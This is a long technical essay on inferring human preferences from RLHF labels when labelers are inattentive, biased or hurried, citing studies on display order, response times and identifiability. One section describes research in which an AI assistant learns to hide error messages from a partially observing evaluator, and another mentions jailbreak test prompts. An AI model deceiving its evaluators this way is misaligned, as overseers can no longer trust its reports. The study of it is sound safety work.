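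*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalyzes this result for each rule separately. It finds that people were reliably more willing to revise their choices for the real rule than for its nonsense version in only two of the six cases. These were transitivity, the rule that someone who picks p over q and q over r should pick p over r, and the rule about removing an option. The effect did not hold for independence, the rule that Savage changed his lottery choice to satisfy. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's own online study of 500 people, participants had likewise changed their lotteries in 31% of conflicts with independence and 31% of conflicts with its nonsense version.

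Bayle and colleagues also tested the rule about removing an option in a new online experiment with 451 people. On average, participants corrected 21% of their violations of the real rule and 7% of their violations of the nonsense one. But 51% had adopted the nonsense rule, which suggests that many had not understood it or were not paying attention. According to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), researchers have run only a handful of experiments on whether such violations are mistakes or intentional.

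These results only slightly weaken the argument against choices about choices. People can sometimes settle a conflict in their own choices, at least when the rule is simple. Yet more than a third of the conflicts remained, and in some cases people gave up the rule instead of the choice. Nielsen and Rehbeck trust the revised choices because participants had more information after seeing the rule and their choices together. Bernheim and Rangel already accept better information as a reason to favor one choice over another, so this reasoning gives no special authority to a choice about rules.

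Ancillary conditions also affected the revisions. In a version where people paid $1 to choose for themselves instead of using a rule, they left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity to revise and 65% at the last, which the researchers attribute to fatigue. A developer who shows a labeler her conflicting picks should therefore ask what she has now noticed. Her revision is informative if she has noticed a missing warning, but if she only wants her answers to match, it adds little beyond consistency.

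### Does saved effort count as welfare?

The time a reader saves by skimming counts towards his own welfare, as it did for the cereal shopper. Suppose a man is choosing between two backup scripts for himself. There is a 10% chance that one of them has a flaw that would cost him $40. If he skims, he picks the flawed script half the time; if he reads closely, which takes $5 worth of his time, he always avoids it. Close reading saves him 0.10 × 0.5 × $40 = $2 on average, which is less than $5, so he is better off skimming. An analyst who looked only at the scripts would wrongly conclude that he should have read more.

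The same $5 of effort should be treated differently when a paid labeler makes the choice. If her label has a one-in-a-hundred chance of deciding which script 1,000 users receive, her close reading is worth 0.01 × 1,000 × $2 = $20 to them, but she receives none of that benefit. Skimming saves her $5 and costs users $20. Her saving is a reason to pay her for her time, but not to give the flawed script a higher score.

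Choices alone reveal little about how it feels to make them, as with the man who always split a prize to avoid guilt. In *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) study the guilt, pride, anxiety and mental strain that come with deciding. When ChatGPT shows a user two replies and asks which is better, he may resent the interruption or enjoy being consulted. He can pick the same reply either way, so his pick does not reveal whether he would have been happier with one reply and no question.

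Some economists try to measure the burden of making a decision by letting people opt out. If someone is indifferent between taking $2 and doing a decision task that reliably pays $3, she seems to value avoiding the task at $1. But opting out may itself bring guilt or effort, and Bernheim and colleagues prove that adding more layers of choice does not help. Any values for the final outcomes can fit the same observed choices if one adjusts the feelings attached to the menus. This goes further than the earlier objection to choices about choices, because even perfectly consistent ones would leave the values of the outcomes unknown.

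Their alternative combines choices with reported feelings. They ask how much of each feeling, such as guilt, pride or satisfaction, each option would bring, use people's choices to estimate how much weight they give to each feeling, and apply those weights to outcomes that someone else selects. In their experiment, people divided small sums with a partner, choosing for example between keeping $2.00 while the partner got $0.50 and keeping $4.00 while the partner got nothing. In other rounds a computer picked the split. The researchers estimated that people were better off with any given split when the computer picked it, and that the difference was larger for less equal splits. People's own choices therefore exaggerated how much they would gain if a planner gave them the fairer split.

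A developer could use this method to find out whether users like being asked to compare replies, but it would not detect hidden faults, because it relies on how people expect to feel. A user who believes the faulty script is safe expects to be satisfied with it.

The user has to read the chosen reply no matter who selected it, so by Bernheim and Rangel's test, the effort of reading it is part of what the reply is worth to the user. A labeler who compares two 900-word replies reads 1,800 words, but a user who receives one of them reads 900, so only the effort of reading those 900 words should count against the reply.

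## Whether choices alone can separate preference from inattention

A developer who wants to disregard inattention first has to find out where it affected the labels, but usually her only evidence is which reply people picked. She could not tell whether the 55% vote for the safe backup script meant that people found the two scripts close in value or that many of them missed the difference. Xing proves that if attention and defaults can differ from pair to pair, choices do not determine the rewards behind them, however many choices the developer collects.

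### Any reward can fit the choices

As before, ℓ(ij) is the log-odds of choosing output i over output j. Pick any rewards v, however absurd, and any attention multipliers β that are not negative. Then set the default for each pair to

η(ij) = ℓ(ij) − β(ij) × [v(i) − v(j)].

Xing's formula adds β(ij) × [v(i) − v(j)] to this default, which gives ℓ(ij) again. So the rewards v reproduce every choice probability exactly, which completes the proof.

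For the two scripts, ℓ is 0.2. One analyst believes the safe script is better by 2 and explains the votes with β = 0.1 and no default. Another believes the faulty script is better by 2, sets β to 1, and supposes that the safe script's appearance gives it a default of 2.2. Both predict that 55% of labelers will choose the safe script, so more votes can't help us decide between them.

The developer could reject the second explanation by assuming that there are no defaults. Every majority must then favor the better output, because β can't be negative. But Xing shows that any rewards that agree with the majorities still fit, if each pair has the multiplier

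β(ij) = ℓ(ij) / [v(i) − v(j)].

In Xing's three-reply example, the log-odds were 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C, and 2 for B over C. All of these rewards reproduce them:

| Rewards of A, B and C | β for A and B | β for A and C | β for B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 1.01, 1, 0 | 40 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 100, 1, 0 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 2 |

The choices now determine that A is best, but A could be barely better than B or better by 99, and training depends on the size of that gap.

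Assuming there are no defaults also leads to an error in the case of the confident wrong answer, which 57% of labelers chose, because it ranks that answer first. The votes would contradict the assumption only if the majorities formed a cycle, since no rewards could then match all of them.

A larger reward model would not help, because the problem is not that the model is too simple. A Bayesian prior would favor some explanations over others, but even a million votes would not change the relative odds of explanations that fit those votes equally well.

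### People who want the opposite of what they choose

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that knowing what a person would do in every situation does not rule out any reward function. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into behavior. The planner contains all her good sense and all her biases. Their proof is that, for any behavior, there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward function is.

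Scientists often deal with such freedom by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function. By this measure, some of the simplest explanations are absurd. A labeler who picks the faulty script might want nothing at all and click by fixed habit. She might be perfectly rational and want to make exactly the clicks she makes. Or she might hate each of those clicks and always do whatever she hates most. Each explanation is little longer than a description of her clicks, and none can be much shorter than that because it has to generate the same clicks.

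An account in which she cares about her files but overlooks certain flaws must also specify which flaws she overlooks. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that this makes realistic accounts longer. They prove that reversing both the reward and the planner changes an account's length very little in any programming language where a few basic operations are short to write. So if there is a realistic account in which she tries to keep her files and sometimes fails, there is another of about the same length in which she tries to lose them and usually fails.

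Armstrong and Mindermann allow any planner, whereas Xing's formula allows only defaults and a β that is never negative. Without defaults, the formula excludes the labeler who wants to lose her files, because she would need a negative β to keep choosing the safe script. Xing considers a fixed set of comparisons, while Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows every choice the person would make in any situation. Their result would therefore still hold in any experiment that varied time limits or display order, unless the experimenter also assumed something about how people make mistakes.

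They call such assumptions normative because the assumptions concern what counts as roughly rational behavior and which goals a person is likely to have, and can't be derived from observation. They compare this to Hume's point that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be. People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes, so they must share assumptions of this kind. For example, hardly anyone would object if a developer assumed that labelers don't want to lose their backups.

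### More labels of the same kind

Fisher information measures how precisely data can pin down an unknown number. A label carries more of it when a small change in the number has a large effect on the label's probabilities. For two unknowns, the information forms a two-by-two matrix. Suppose there is no default, and q is the probability of choosing the better output. Xing calculates that, for the unknowns Δ and β, the matrix is q(1 − q) times

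- β² and βΔ in the top row,
- βΔ and Δ² in the bottom row.

The data can pin down both unknowns only if the determinant of this matrix is above zero. Leaving out the common factor, it is

β² × Δ² − βΔ × βΔ = 0.

Such a matrix has rank one, so the labels carry information about only one combination of the unknowns, the product βΔ. A million labels would multiply every entry by a million, but the determinant would still be zero. We could estimate very precisely that βΔ is 0.2 and still not know whether Δ is 0.2, 2 or 20. If the default is unknown too, the labels identify only the sum η + βΔ.

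If the developer knows β, collecting more labels helps estimate Δ, but low attention means many more are needed. The information about Δ in one label is β²q(1 − q), which is at most β²/4. When the vote is nearly even, cutting β to a tenth therefore cuts the information per label to about a hundredth.

This affects which pairs are worth labeling. In the Bradley–Terry model, a label is most informative when the vote is near 50%, so a developer may spend her budget on those pairs. Suppose one reply is better by a gap of 1, and either is equally likely to be the better one. Each reply then has a 50% chance of being chosen, whatever β is. But the label carries about 0.16 bits of information about which reply is better when β is 1, about 0.002 bits when β is 0.1, and none when β is zero. A developer who chooses uncertain pairs may therefore spend her budget on the ones that labelers can't judge.

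Xing also derives a minimum number of labels. Suppose the developer knows that one reply is better by δ but not which one, and accepts a probability α of getting it wrong. Each label separates the two possibilities by a fixed amount, these amounts add up over independent labels, and a reliable answer needs a large enough total. The result is

n ≥ 2(1 − 2α)² / [βδ × tanh(βδ/2)],

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which is close to its argument when the argument is small. For a 5% error and a gap of 1, the numerator is 2 × 0.9² = 1.62. With β = 1 the denominator is about 0.46, so the developer needs at least 4 labels. With β = 0.1 it is about 0.005, and she needs at least 325.

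Any method needs at least this many labels and may need more. The best rule for this task is to follow the majority, and direct calculation shows that it needs 11 labels at β = 1 and about 1,080 at β = 0.1. If labelers work at β = 0.1 when they have thirty seconds and at β = 1 when they have ten minutes, the quick labels would take nine hours in total and the slow ones less than two. If β might be arbitrarily close to zero, no number of labels guarantees the right answer. If a default favors the worse reply strongly enough, collecting more labels makes the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

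### What display order can reveal

To learn more, the developer has to add an assumption, a different kind of data, or both. One way is to vary the menu and assume an attention filter, but this reveals nothing when labelers see only pairs. Another is to vary the order of the two replies, which takes almost no effort. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) shows what a developer could infer from the resulting choices, even if each labeler sees the pair only once.

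Suppose 70% of labelers choose reply A when it appears first, and 40% choose it when it appears second. The developer randomizes the order, so the labelers who see each order are alike on average. She assumes that order does not affect which reply people prefer, and that no one rejects a reply because it appears first. Anyone who chooses A when it appears second would then also choose it when it appears first, so 40% choose A in either order. When A appears first, 30% choose B, so by the same reasoning 30% choose B in either order. The remaining 30% choose whichever reply appears first.

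70% of labelers choose consistently, including 40% who always choose A. Goldin and Reck assume that people who choose the same option under every condition prefer it, so 40/70, or 57%, of the consistent labelers prefer A. We can't infer the preferences of the other 30%, who choose inconsistently, from their choices. The share of all labelers who prefer A therefore lies between 40%, if the inconsistent labelers all prefer B, and 70%, if they all prefer A.

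This is more than P* could provide here. Using P* would require each labeler's choices in both orders, and it would still not rank the replies for the 30% of labelers who follow the order.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that order affects everyone in the same direction. Goldin and Reck show that if some labelers favor the reply they read last, at least 57% of the consistent labelers prefer A, but the share in the population could be anywhere from 10% to 100%. The majority choice can even be wrong in both orders. Suppose that 20% of labelers prefer A and always choose it. The other 80% prefer B, but half of them always pick the first reply and half always pick the second. Then 60% choose A whichever order the developer uses.

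Labelers who follow the order may have different preferences from those who don't. Goldin and Reck found a difference of this kind in data on workplace pensions, where some employees had to opt in and others had to opt out. Employees' sensitivity to the default was strongly related to whether they preferred to enroll.

One remedy is to estimate preferences separately within groups of similar people. Suppose a quarter of the labelers are programmers, who choose A 85% of the time when it comes first and 70% when it comes second. For the others, the figures are 65% and 30%. By the same arithmetic, A is preferred by about 82% of the consistent programmers and about 46% of the consistent labelers among the others. If preferences are unrelated to consistency within each group, then about 55% of all labelers prefer A.

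Another remedy is to change how easily order sways people without changing what they prefer. Goldin and Reck suggest time pressure, or asking people to memorize a ten-digit number. Suppose the figures of 70% and 40% come from labelers with thirty seconds. With ten minutes, a similar group chooses A 68% of the time when it comes first and 58% when it comes second. Now 58% always choose A and 32% always choose B, so the extra time has made another 20% of people consistent, 18% choosing A and 2% choosing B. Therefore, 90% of the people who follow the order only when rushed prefer A, compared with 57% of those who were consistent all along.

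The assumption that consistent choices reveal preferences can fail when flaws are hidden. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that their method fails when people make the same mistake under every condition. If everyone overlooked the flaw in the faulty backup script in both orders and chose that script for its layout, their method would rank it first, as P* would. Varying the order can remove the effect of position from η, but it does not show whether β is low. In the example with more time, some labelers who consistently chose B at thirty seconds might find a flaw in B and switch to A. The calculation would then be wrong, because it assumes that consistent labelers do not change their choices.

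### What response times and gaze add

The rotated-bar experiment that Xing used to compare people's attention multipliers also recorded how long each person took to choose and where they looked.

A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer to the target angle, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was, because the closer bar could be on either side whether the difference was small or large. A single response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, which is far more than a choice carried but still weak evidence. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

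Gaze was related to choices as a default would be. For a given gap, an extra second spent looking at one bar was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, nearly as much as a one-step improvement in the bar. Looking at a bar may make people more likely to choose it, but people may also look longer at a bar they are already leaning towards.

Xing concludes that response time gives a developer enough information to tell a near-tie from a large gap that labelers failed to resolve. I doubt that the experiment supports this. Participants judged angles, which they could see at a glance, and the task had no equivalent of a flaw forty lines into a program. The experiment shows that people answer faster when a visible gap is larger. A labeler who misses a flaw might answer quickly because the tidy script looks fine, or slowly because she is searching for a difference she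 can't find.

The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use widely for choices between two options, makes the difficulty clearer. In this model, evidence builds up over time with random noise, and the person chooses when the total reaches a threshold b in favor of one option. The average speed at which evidence builds up towards the better option is the drift, v. The log-odds of choosing that option are 2bv. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, point out that choices alone therefore reveal only the product of threshold and drift, much as they reveal only βΔ in Xing's formula. Response times separate the two, because a careful person with weak evidence takes longer than a hasty person with strong evidence. The average time is

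b × (probability of the better choice − probability of the worse choice) / v.

But the drift depends on the evidence that reaches the person. If a labeler takes in only a tenth of a difference in value, her drift is a tenth of what it would otherwise be. Here are three ways to get a vote of 55%, with time in arbitrary units:

| | Hasty | Close | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| True difference in value | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
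| Fraction that reaches the labeler | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Drift | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Threshold | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Share choosing the better option | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Average response time | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |

Response time distinguishes the hasty labeler from the other two cases, but not the close comparison from the hidden one, because the model predicts the same choices and times for both.

Echenique and colleagues instead aim to average the preferences of people who disagree. Suppose that 70% of labelers mildly prefer A, with a drift of 0.5 towards it, and 30% strongly prefer B, with a drift of 2 towards B. If everyone's threshold is 1, about 52% choose A, although the average drift favors B. The researchers prove that averaging the choices with more weight on very fast answers recovers the average drift, even if labelers are anonymous and each answers only once.

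Echenique and colleagues tested the method on 13,793 decisions by 98 people between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. With 5,000 decisions, their estimate had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with the average preference, where 1 means the two point in exactly the same direction. Estimates from choices alone scored 0.993 to 0.994. The gain is small, and the average preference used as the target was itself an average of Bradley–Terry fits to each person's choices. The method also assumes that all labelers have the same threshold. They acknowledge that caution may vary between labelers and over time, and it would vary if some labelers skimmed and others read closely.

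*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes weaker assumptions. Some people are slow at everything and some texts take longer to read, so the method compares response times only within similar groups, such as one labeler's own answers. It trains the reward model to put a larger gap between the scores of two options when the labeler chose between them faster. In tests on artificial data, it matched a Bradley–Terry model with 61–83% as much data. However, the response times in those tests were simulated, and the test with language models used agreement between labelers instead. If a labeler picks the faulty script at a glance because it looks tidy, this method would treat her speed as a sign that she strongly prefers it.

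*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) also recommends recording response times, because doing so takes almost no extra effort. It proposes a training method in which small errors in the model of response times do not bias the learned rewards. However, labelers who answer quickly because they missed something can still bias those rewards.

### When the evaluator never saw what happened

Sometimes the labeler cannot see the important fact. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study evaluators who see only part of what an AI system did in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their main example, an AI assistant installs software and the evaluator reads a log of the results. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. If the evaluator takes a log without errors as a good sign, ordinary training teaches the assistant to hide its failures. If she is too suspicious of missing output,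 training may teach the assistant to produce long logs that she would rather not read.

Lang and colleagues then ask what a developer could infer if she knew exactly what the evaluator believed on seeing each log. They assume that the evaluator judges a log by the average value of everything that might have produced it, weighted by how likely she thinks each possibility is. Suppose a log reports a successful installation, and she thinks there is an 80% chance that the assistant did nothing unusual and a 20% chance that it would have hidden any errors. If the honest success is worth 1 to her and the other is worth −4, the log is worth

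0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0.

It would also be worth 0 if the honest success were worth −1 and the other were worth 4. She would give the same feedback in both cases, so a developer who knew her beliefs perfectly could still train an assistant that prefers to hide errors.

Lang and colleagues use the term "ambiguity" for what remains undetermined, and they prove exactly when it disappears. In their framework, the value of a sequence of events is the sum of the values of its steps, apart from any discount for delay. The same step can occur in several sequences, so feedback on one log can help determine the value of another. In one of their examples, about installing the software package NumPy, these shared steps determine all the values up to a constant. When there is no ambiguity, small errors about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

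Ordinary training failed in four small simulations. Accounting for the evaluator's beliefs produced the best behavior in three of them, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck because the feedback left some ambiguity.

The framework also helps with facts that are on the screen but go unread. Suppose eye tracking shows that a labeler never looked at the line in a script that deletes the old backup. The developer can treat that line as if it had been missing. The labeler's choice then reveals how much she values scripts that look like this one, averaged over what she assumes they do. Even a perfect record of what she noticed can't show what she thinks of deleting the backup, because she never considered it. To find out, the developer would have to show her the line and ask again.

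### What a record of attention cannot decide

Records of timing and gaze, together with questions about what labelers saw, could help a lot in determining how much they noticed. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, gives an example from conference peer review. One reviewer writes 800 words and another writes 400. The first may know more, or may just have more time, as a senior professor with a light teaching load would compared with a postdoc writing at midnight. More information about their schedules would help separate expertise from spare time.

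It would not show whose style an AI assistant for reviewers should learn, or whether the assistant should soften a review that its writer meant to be harsh. The slides treat the decision to follow people's preferences or override them as a choice of values, and list fatigue and severe harm to others among the possible reasons to override. Evidence can show that a reviewer was tired, but someone still has to decide whether her judgement should count for less as a result.

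The same question arises with the figures from the display-order example. Goldin and Reck note that someone who thinks inconsistent people have no preferences that matter can use the 57% among consistent labelers. Someone who thinks everyone has a preference worth counting needs the population share, which, without further assumptions, is known only to lie between 40% and 70%. More data on display order would not show which share a reward model should use.

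In the backup scripts example, if the record shows that most labelers missed the flaw, nearly everyone would agree to trust those who saw it. Deciding whose judgment to trust is harder in the case of the man who wants to open a café. Suppose the record shows that he read both replies to the end, went back twice to the figures for the winter months, and could repeat them correctly an hour later, but still preferred the reply that encouraged him. His sister read the same replies just as carefully and preferred the one that told him to keep his savings.

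## What each target requires of training

After choosing a target, a developer still needs labels and a loss function that train the reward model toward it. Suppose one reply to a question is fluent but contains a hidden error, and another is plain and correct. Given thirty seconds, 60% of labelers choose the fluent reply, but given ten minutes, only 25% do. This hypothetical example is enough to show how the targets differ.

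### Fitting the pooled choices

On the first view, the developer pools all the labels and minimizes the ordinary loss, −log P(chosen over rejected). The reward model then fits the pooled share. If 90% of the labels are quick, the share choosing the fluent reply is

0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 25% = 56.5%,

so the fluent reply gets the higher score. If half the labels are quick, the share is 42.5% and the plain reply gets the higher score. The ranking switches when about 71% of the labels are quick. Labelers behave the same way in both datasets, so the developer's budget has picked the winner. One ten-minute label takes as long as twenty quick ones, which makes a mostly quick dataset the likelier of the two.

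Reading time is an example of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, and the developer could remove the problem by giving the reward model the time limit as an input. The model could then predict both the 60% and the 25% correctly, but it would have two scores for each reply, and the developer would have to decide which one to train the language model on. A defender of revealed choice might pick the thirty-second score because users skim too. That would be consistent, but the error would still affect users who skim.

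### Leaving the pair unranked

Labelers' choices are noisy and rarely unanimous, so a developer who favors P* would probably apply it to majorities. One reply would then rank above another only if the second never won a majority under either time limit. Here most labelers favor the fluent reply under the short limit and the plain one under the long limit, so the pair stays unranked. The obvious procedure is to drop such pairs and fit the ordinary loss to the rest.

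Even if the developer drops the pair from training, the reward model can still score both replies, and it will probably score the more fluent one higher if fluent replies won most of the remaining pairs. To abstain, the developer needs something more, such as a second model that predicts when majorities would conflict. Where it predicts a conflict, training could leave the odds between the two replies unchanged, or the developer could send the pair to more careful labelers.

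A simpler filter, which keeps the pairs on which several labelers agree without varying their time, can make the distortion worse. If each quick labeler independently chooses the fluent reply over the plain one 60% of the time, three of them all choose the fluent reply 0.6³ = 21.6% of the time and the plain one 0.4³ = 6.4% of the time. Among similar pairs that pass the filter, the fluent reply wins 77% of the time, up from 60%. The filter triples the log-odds of whichever reply the majority favors.

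*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) offers some support for filtering. In a test on artificial data, the researchers gave between 10% and 80% of the pairs a choice probability between 40% and 60%. As that share grew, the learned rewards got worse, and the researchers suggest that developers may need to filter out ambiguous pairs. But they had made those votes uninformative by design. In real data, near-even votes include the hidden comparisons, so dropping them removes the errors that the reward model most needs to learn about.

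*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) simulated a recommender system that can withhold suggestions. In the simulation, 250 artificial travelers chose leisure trips in a grid-shaped city for 60 days. One version of the recommender suggested an outing only if it estimated at least a 60% chance that the enjoyment would outweigh the burden of getting there. It made no suggestion 62% of the time, compared with 33% for an ordinary recommender, and the average value of a trip rose from 0.089 to 0.231. With a threshold of 90%, it made no suggestions at all.

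This bears only loosely on P*. The recommender abstains when its estimate of a traveler's utility is too low or too uncertain, not when the traveler's choices conflict. If travelers consistently picked a disappointing restaurant, the recommender could still decline to suggest it, but P* would rank it first. The simulation is more useful for showing that the value of abstaining depends on what happens instead. When the recommender abstains, travelers choose their own outing, whereas a language model that gets no guidance keeps its starting odds, which may already favor the fluent reply.

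### Estimating attention

For the third target, the developer replaces the Bradley–Terry log-odds in the loss with Xing's η + βΔ. In favor of the plain reply, the log-odds are 1.10 in the slow labels and −0.41 in the quick ones. If the fluent reply's tone has the same pull under both time limits, η is the same and disappears when we subtract one from the other:

(slow β − quick β) × Δ = 1.10 − (−0.41) ≈ 1.5.

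So if extra time raises attention, Δ is positive and the plain reply is better. The developer can conclude this without knowing either β, but she needs both to find the size of the gap. If β is 1 for slow labels and 0.1 for quick ones, Δ is about 1.7. If the values are 0.5 and 0.1, Δ is about 3.8. The sign of Δ also depends on the assumption about tone. If the slow labelers had turned against polished writing because it reminded them of advertising, the same votes could have come from two replies of equal value.

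When only quick labels are available, using a low β to discount them can do harm. If the developer assigns inattentive labels a β of 0.1 and assumes no default, the fitted gap is 0.41/0.1, or about 4.1, in favor of the fluent reply. Each label moves the reward model's parameters less, but towards a more extreme answer.

### Letting a judge set the rationality of each choice

Horter and colleagues avoid this problem by letting β depend on which reply the labeler chose. An AI judge estimates the probability D that the chosen reply reflects a cognitive bias, and the method sets

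β = 1 / [1 + exp(−k(θ − D))].

With k = 30 and θ = 0.4, the values they used for their larger dataset, a choice with D = 0.3 gets a β of 0.95 and a choice with D = 0.5 gets 0.05. Two labels on the same pair can therefore have very different weights. Quick labels favor the fluent reply over the plain one by 60 to 40, so the fitted reward ranks the plain reply first if choices of it get a β more than 1.5 times as large as choices of the fluent one.

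The researchers tested the method on about 30,000 multiple-choice cases designed to bring out biases such as anchoring. They paired each correct answer with the one the bias favors, and simulated labelers who picked the biased answer three times out of four. They then trained a reward model on these labels, used it to train a language model, and tested the language model on 2,900 new questions. The language model answered 67.6% correctly, compared with 42.4% before training. With β fixed at either 0.1 or 1, it answered about 1.8% correctly.

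It makes sense that every fixed β failed, because scaling a gap cannot reverse it. Results on a smaller dataset, with only 21 test questions, also showed that the method works because β depends on the chosen answer. The language model answered 54.6% correctly with this dependence, compared with 9.4% when β depended only on how likely the question was to provoke a bias.

The judge therefore has to identify the biased answer. For the 21 kinds of bias it identified more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points relative to a fixed β. For the four it identified less than 55% of the time, accuracy rose by at most 1 point. A judge that missed the error in the fluent reply would give both choices a similar β and leave the fluent reply ranked higher. If the judge could reliably spot such errors, the developer might as well have it label the pair.

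The test used no human labelers, and its questions had right answers. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that it risks being paternalistic for a language model to override what people said they preferred, but say they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological research has shown that people choose less rationally. This is a good defense when the labeler has made an error in probability, but it doesn't justify letting the model overrule the man deciding whether to open a café.

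### Fewer labels, made with more care

The informed target has the simplest loss. The developer fits the ordinary Bradley–Terry model to the slow labels alone, which gives the plain reply a lead of 1.10. She can afford fewer slow labels, but she may need far fewer, as the bound on label numbers implied. A majority of nine slow labelers picks the plain reply about 95% of the time, whereas a majority of 101 quick labelers picks the fluent one about 98% of the time.

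If some of the 25% who chose the fluent reply missed the error even in ten minutes, the true lead is larger than 1.10.

She can also combine the two kinds of label. One statistical approach, prediction-powered inference, uses cheap labels everywhere and corrects them with a smaller random sample that has both kinds:

loss = quick-label loss on all pairs + (slow-label loss − quick-label loss) on the sample.

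On average this equals the loss she would get from slow labels on every pair. It is more precise than using the sample alone if quick labels predict slow ones well, but they predict poorly when the difference is hidden. *ABC-Align* (2026) builds on this approach. One of its experiments combines noisy but unbiased labels with labels from an artificial teacher, whose values the researchers tilt in a random direction by an amount they control.

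### Bringing labelers closer to the model

A developer can try to get labelers to choose the way the loss assumes, instead of changing the loss to suit the labelers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a delivery game on a grid. Subjects learned how many points each object and type of terrain was worth, then chose between pairs of short routes. The researchers compared a model in which people add up the points collected along a route with one in which they judge how far each decision fell short of the best one available.

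The first experiment, with about 40 people per group, displayed the relevant total beside each route. The second taught ten people per group to calculate it. Both brought choices significantly closer to the intended model (p < 0.01). The third experiment, with nine people per group, changed only the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices slightly towards the points model (p < 0.05). A question about better decision-making had no significant effect.

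Choices that fitted the model better did not always lead to a better learned reward. People who had learned to add up points did so reliably, but the rewards learned from their choices were comparatively poor at producing good routes. The researchers attribute this to an identification problem in the points model. Other subjects learned a rule in one game and applied it in another. For them, training in the decision-quality rule had no significant effect, and the researchers suspect fatigue was the reason.

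A developer might teach labelers to check each claim in the fluent reply, or ask them which reply contains fewer errors. The experiments give some reason to try this, but their subjects knew what everything was worth and could see the whole route, whereas the labeler has not seen the error. The researchers also excluded answers of "can't tell", which may be the most honest answer when part of the comparison is hidden.

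Instructions can also affect choices in less obvious ways. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) found that people's choices depend on how capable they think the system is. For example, someone who expects a self-driving car to steer perfectly may prefer a short road along a cliff to a longer, safer one. They also found that simple priming can change people's choices.

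### Caution over the rewards that fit

On the fifth view there may be no single ranking to recover, and even a developer who thinks there is one may be unable to identify it. She can then look for a language model that does acceptably under every reward she can't rule out, by maximizing

the lowest value, over those rewards, of (new model's average reward − starting model's average reward).

Suppose the developer allows any gap from 0.41 in favor of the fluent reply to 1.10 in favor of the plain one. Shifting probability towards either reply could then make things worse, so the cautious choice is to leave the odds alone. If a third reply were both fluent and correct, and beat the other two under both time limits, she could safely shift probability towards it. But caution needs assumptions too. Xing proves that any rewards fit the choices when attention and defaults can vary freely, so a developer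 who ruled nothing out would never change the model.

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed in 2023, gives each reply a range of possible scores instead of one. In one version, reply a has a mean score μ(a) and a standard deviation σ(a), and the loss when someone chooses a over b is

−log Φ([μ(a) − μ(b)] / √[σ(a)² + σ(b)²]),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide range has much the same effect as a low β, because it moves the predicted vote towards one half without reducing the difference between the means. A single pair cannot show whether the means are close or the ranges wide, but comparisons with many other replies can help.

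The researchers trained such models on a mixture of labels. Some labelers had picked the more helpful reply and others the more harmless one, but the training data did not include which task each label came from. The researchers measured how much of the variation in scores the replies themselves explained, which should be lower when something hidden affects the labels. The replies explained 53% of the variation for the mixture, compared with 89% for the helpfulness labels alone and 77% for the harmlessness labels alone.

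They also tested prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. A second distributional version did so for 32% when the researchers used its average scores, but for 13% when they used the bottom 1% of each reply's range of scores. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66% either way, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) extends the mean-and-spread version and evaluates it on four datasets in which several people labeled each pair.

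The method worked on these prompts because some labelers had been looking for harm, so the labels disagreed. If every label on the fluent reply were quick, the labels would not show this disagreement about its error. Using the bottom of the range also requires fixing one reply's value as a point of comparison, and the choice of reply can change which one wins without changing the predicted votes. Suppose the plain reply is worth 0 under both time limits. The fluent one is then worth 0.41 in quick labels and −1.10 in slow ones, so it loses when judged by its worst value. If the fluent reply is instead worth 0 under both, the plain one is worth −0.41 in quick labels and 1.10 in slow ones, so the plain one loses.

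### How optimization enlarges a small error

The table shows the result of each procedure for a language model that starts out writing each reply half the time. As before, training multiplies the starting odds by exp(gap/λ), where λ = 0.5 is the weight of the penalty on drifting from the starting model.

| Procedure | Plain reply's lead | Share of fluent replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled labels, 90% quick | −0.26 | 63% |
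| Pooled labels, half quick | 0.30 | 35% |
| Pair unranked, or caution over both kinds of label | None assigned | 50% |
| Slow labels only | 1.10 | 10% |
| Attention model, β of 1 (slow) and 0.1 (quick) | 1.67 | 3% |
| Attention model, β of 0.5 (slow) and 0.1 (quick) | 3.76 | Under 0.1% |

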